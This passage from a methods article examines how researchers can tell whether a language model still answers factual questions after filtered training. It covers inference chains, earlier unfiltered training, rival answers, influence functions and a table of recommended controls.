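2. The Sorbonne is a university in Paris.
3. So Lind probably lives in Paris.

A co-occurrence filter for Lind and Paris keeps both premises, because the first doesn't name Paris and the second doesn't name Lind. Subject matching deletes the first, and the second alone doesn't connect Lind to Paris. Even with both premises, it isn't certain that Lind lives in Paris, since some professors commute, but a model only has to assign Paris a higher probability than four other cities.

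If "Lind" often occurs near "Sorbonne" and "Sorbonne" near "Paris", these two associations may be enough to raise the model's score for "Paris" in a sentence about Lind, even if the model doesn't reason in steps. In practice it will be hard to tell such an indirect association from an inference.

The two-step questions about Andoria show that large models can combine two facts but often fail to, even when they know both. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with invented families shows that small models can infer a missing statement when the training text is varied enough. Neither experiment shows how often models make such inferences from ordinary text. Sindlinger and colleagues concede that if a model builds a fact from several pieces of text, no set of deleted sentences can fully isolate it.

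To test whether a model is using a chain of facts, researchers can train one extra model without the sentences linking Lind to the Sorbonne and another without those linking the Sorbonne to Paris. The second deletion is more informative because it leaves every sentence about Lind in place. If the second model no longer chooses Paris for Lind but still chooses it for people with no connection to the Sorbonne, the original model was probably using the chain. A program can help find such chains by searching Wikidata for entities that connect a test subject to its object.

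### Earlier training that nobody filtered

The filter can't affect what a model learned before it was trained on the filtered text, as in the OLMo 2 experiment and the English stage of the Persian study. In the Persian study this is intentional, because English is the source the researchers want to measure.

Oji and colleagues offer two signs that the remaining answers come from English. The first is that the subject-filtered model gets 39.9% of questions right in Persian when it knows the answer in English, 15.5 points more than when it doesn't. For the English-only model, the gap is only 3.4 points. The researchers argue that if the gap arose because some facts are easier, the English-only model would show a large gap too. That argument is weak, because a model that can barely read Persian would do badly even on the easy questions. A model trained only on filtered Persian text would be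 a fairer comparison.

The second sign is more convincing. Among facts that the subject-filtered model knows in English, Persian accuracy stays near the floor for subjects that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the English corpus, but reaches 46% to 51% for those that appear between 100,000 and 10 million times. The Persian corpus no longer contained any of these subjects' names, so their fame in Persian text can't easily explain the difference.

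Earlier training can't explain every case, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained their filtered models from scratch, and these models still kept more than half of the learned facts. Researchers who start from an existing model should count how often each test fact occurs in its earlier training data, or filter that data too if they want to rule out earlier training as the source.

### Rival answers

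Since the test ranks candidates, a model can gain a correct answer because a wrong one becomes less likely. Invented scores show how this could happen in the example that Sindlinger and colleagues give, the capital of the Czech Republic:

| Model | Prague | Warsaw | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −18.4 | −18.1 | Warsaw |
| Filtered | −18.4 | −19.0 | Prague |

Only the score for Warsaw has changed, because the filter deleted sentences about that city.

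Chance can also produce this kind of gain. If rival answers are the cause instead, the full model's wrong answers should often be objects whose sentences the filter deleted, a pattern that chance should not produce.

The filter can also make the model favor a wrong answer. Co-occurrence match deletes the sentences that link Einstein to Princeton but keeps those that link him to Berlin, where he lived for many years. The model may then prefer Berlin more strongly than a model that had read nothing about him, and score below its true floor. Some of the drop in accuracy after co-occurrence removal could therefore come from the sentences that remain. To test this, researchers could train another model without any sentence that names the subject together with any of the five candidates, so that all the candidates are treated alike.

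### Which sentences influence an answer most

Sindlinger and colleagues also looked for the training sentences behind individual answers. An influence function estimates how much training on a sentence $z$ helped the model with a test sentence $q$:

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the loss, and its gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss changes with each model parameter. $H$ describes how the average training loss curves, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. The estimate is large when changing the parameters to predict $z$ better also makes $q$ more probable. Calculating $H$ exactly is impractical for a language model, so the researchers approximated it.

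The study used its most consistent approximation of influence to select the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences for each fact. Of these, 66% named only one of the two entities and only 19% named both. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", though most of these also named a correct entity. Depending on the relation, another 4% to 9% stated the relation with a different answer, and 2% to 13% contained only the relation's wording, such as "capital of", with neither entity.

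Sentences naming both entities are very rare but take almost one in five of the top places, so individually they are far more influential than other sentences. The researchers searched a sample of five million sentences, plus the deleted sentences for the fact. If 100 of these name both entities, that is about one in 50,000.

This filter also deleted some of the single-name sentences, because it removes lone mentions of less common entities. Others may rank highly because the researchers rescaled all gradients to the same length, which they think gives too much weight to a name in a very short sentence. The sentence "Buenos Aires, October 23." contains no test fact, but it probably makes the model more likely to write "Buenos Aires" after any subject, which would change the answer prior.

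The analysis covers only facts the filtered model lost. The 398 facts it kept are more relevant here, and researchers could run the same search on the filtered model to see which remaining sentences support them.

### Why no filter removes all the evidence

If sentences that name only one entity help a model answer, deleting every statement of a fact still leaves evidence for it. For example, a page about Einstein's walks with colleagues from the Institute for Advanced Study makes Princeton a more likely answer for where he died, even if the page mentions neither the town nor his death. The filter would have to delete every mention of Einstein to remove such hints, which would bring back the problem of unfamiliar names.

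Grammar is easier to filter than facts. In the same study, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences containing one of four grammatical constructions and tested whether the model could still tell correct examples from incorrect ones. With the two largest amounts of training text, accuracy fell to about chance or lower for three of the four. A program can list the few words that most of these constructions depend on, such as "himself" or "anymore", but it can't list everything that makes Princeton a good guess.

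A more gradual approach than subject removal or neutral replacement would be to delete every sentence naming both the subject and the object, then a quarter, half or three quarters of the remaining sentences about the subject. If accuracy falls steadily as more of these sentences are deleted, but the model still recognises the name, they were probably supplying hints. Researchers can check recognition by asking something the name alone doesn't reveal, such as whether the person was a scientist or a singer, as long as enough of the remaining text contains that information.

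Researchers could also change the fact instead of deleting it, for example by replacing "Princeton" with "Boston" in every sentence that says where Einstein died. A model that still chooses Princeton must be relying on other text or on statements that the search missed. A model that chooses Boston has learned the altered statements, which also shows that it recognises Einstein's name. Because the corpus would then contain false statements, this design tests which evidence the model follows, not what it would do without the fact.

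### Controls to report

Besides a random-removal control and repeated training runs, a study should report controls for the reasons why a filtered model can still answer.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is spread over several sentences | Repeat co-occurrence match on paragraphs | Accuracy falls well below its level after sentence matching |
| Answer prior | Score the candidates with a neutral subject | The neutral scores pick the right answer about as often |
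| The name suggests the answer | Use close and random wrong candidates, and invented people with similar names | Accuracy is much higher with random candidates, or the invented people get the same answers |
| The names are linked without the relation | Calculate the negation ratio, after checking it on known facts | The ratio is near 1 for test facts but not for known ones |
| Inference from related facts | Delete a premise that doesn't name the subject | The model loses the conclusion |
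| Earlier, unfiltered training | Filter the earlier stage as well, or compare facts by their frequency in it | Accuracy falls, or is higher for facts that were common in that stage |
| A rival answer became weaker | List the full model's wrong answers on questions that only the filtered model gets right | Many are objects whose sentences the filter deleted |
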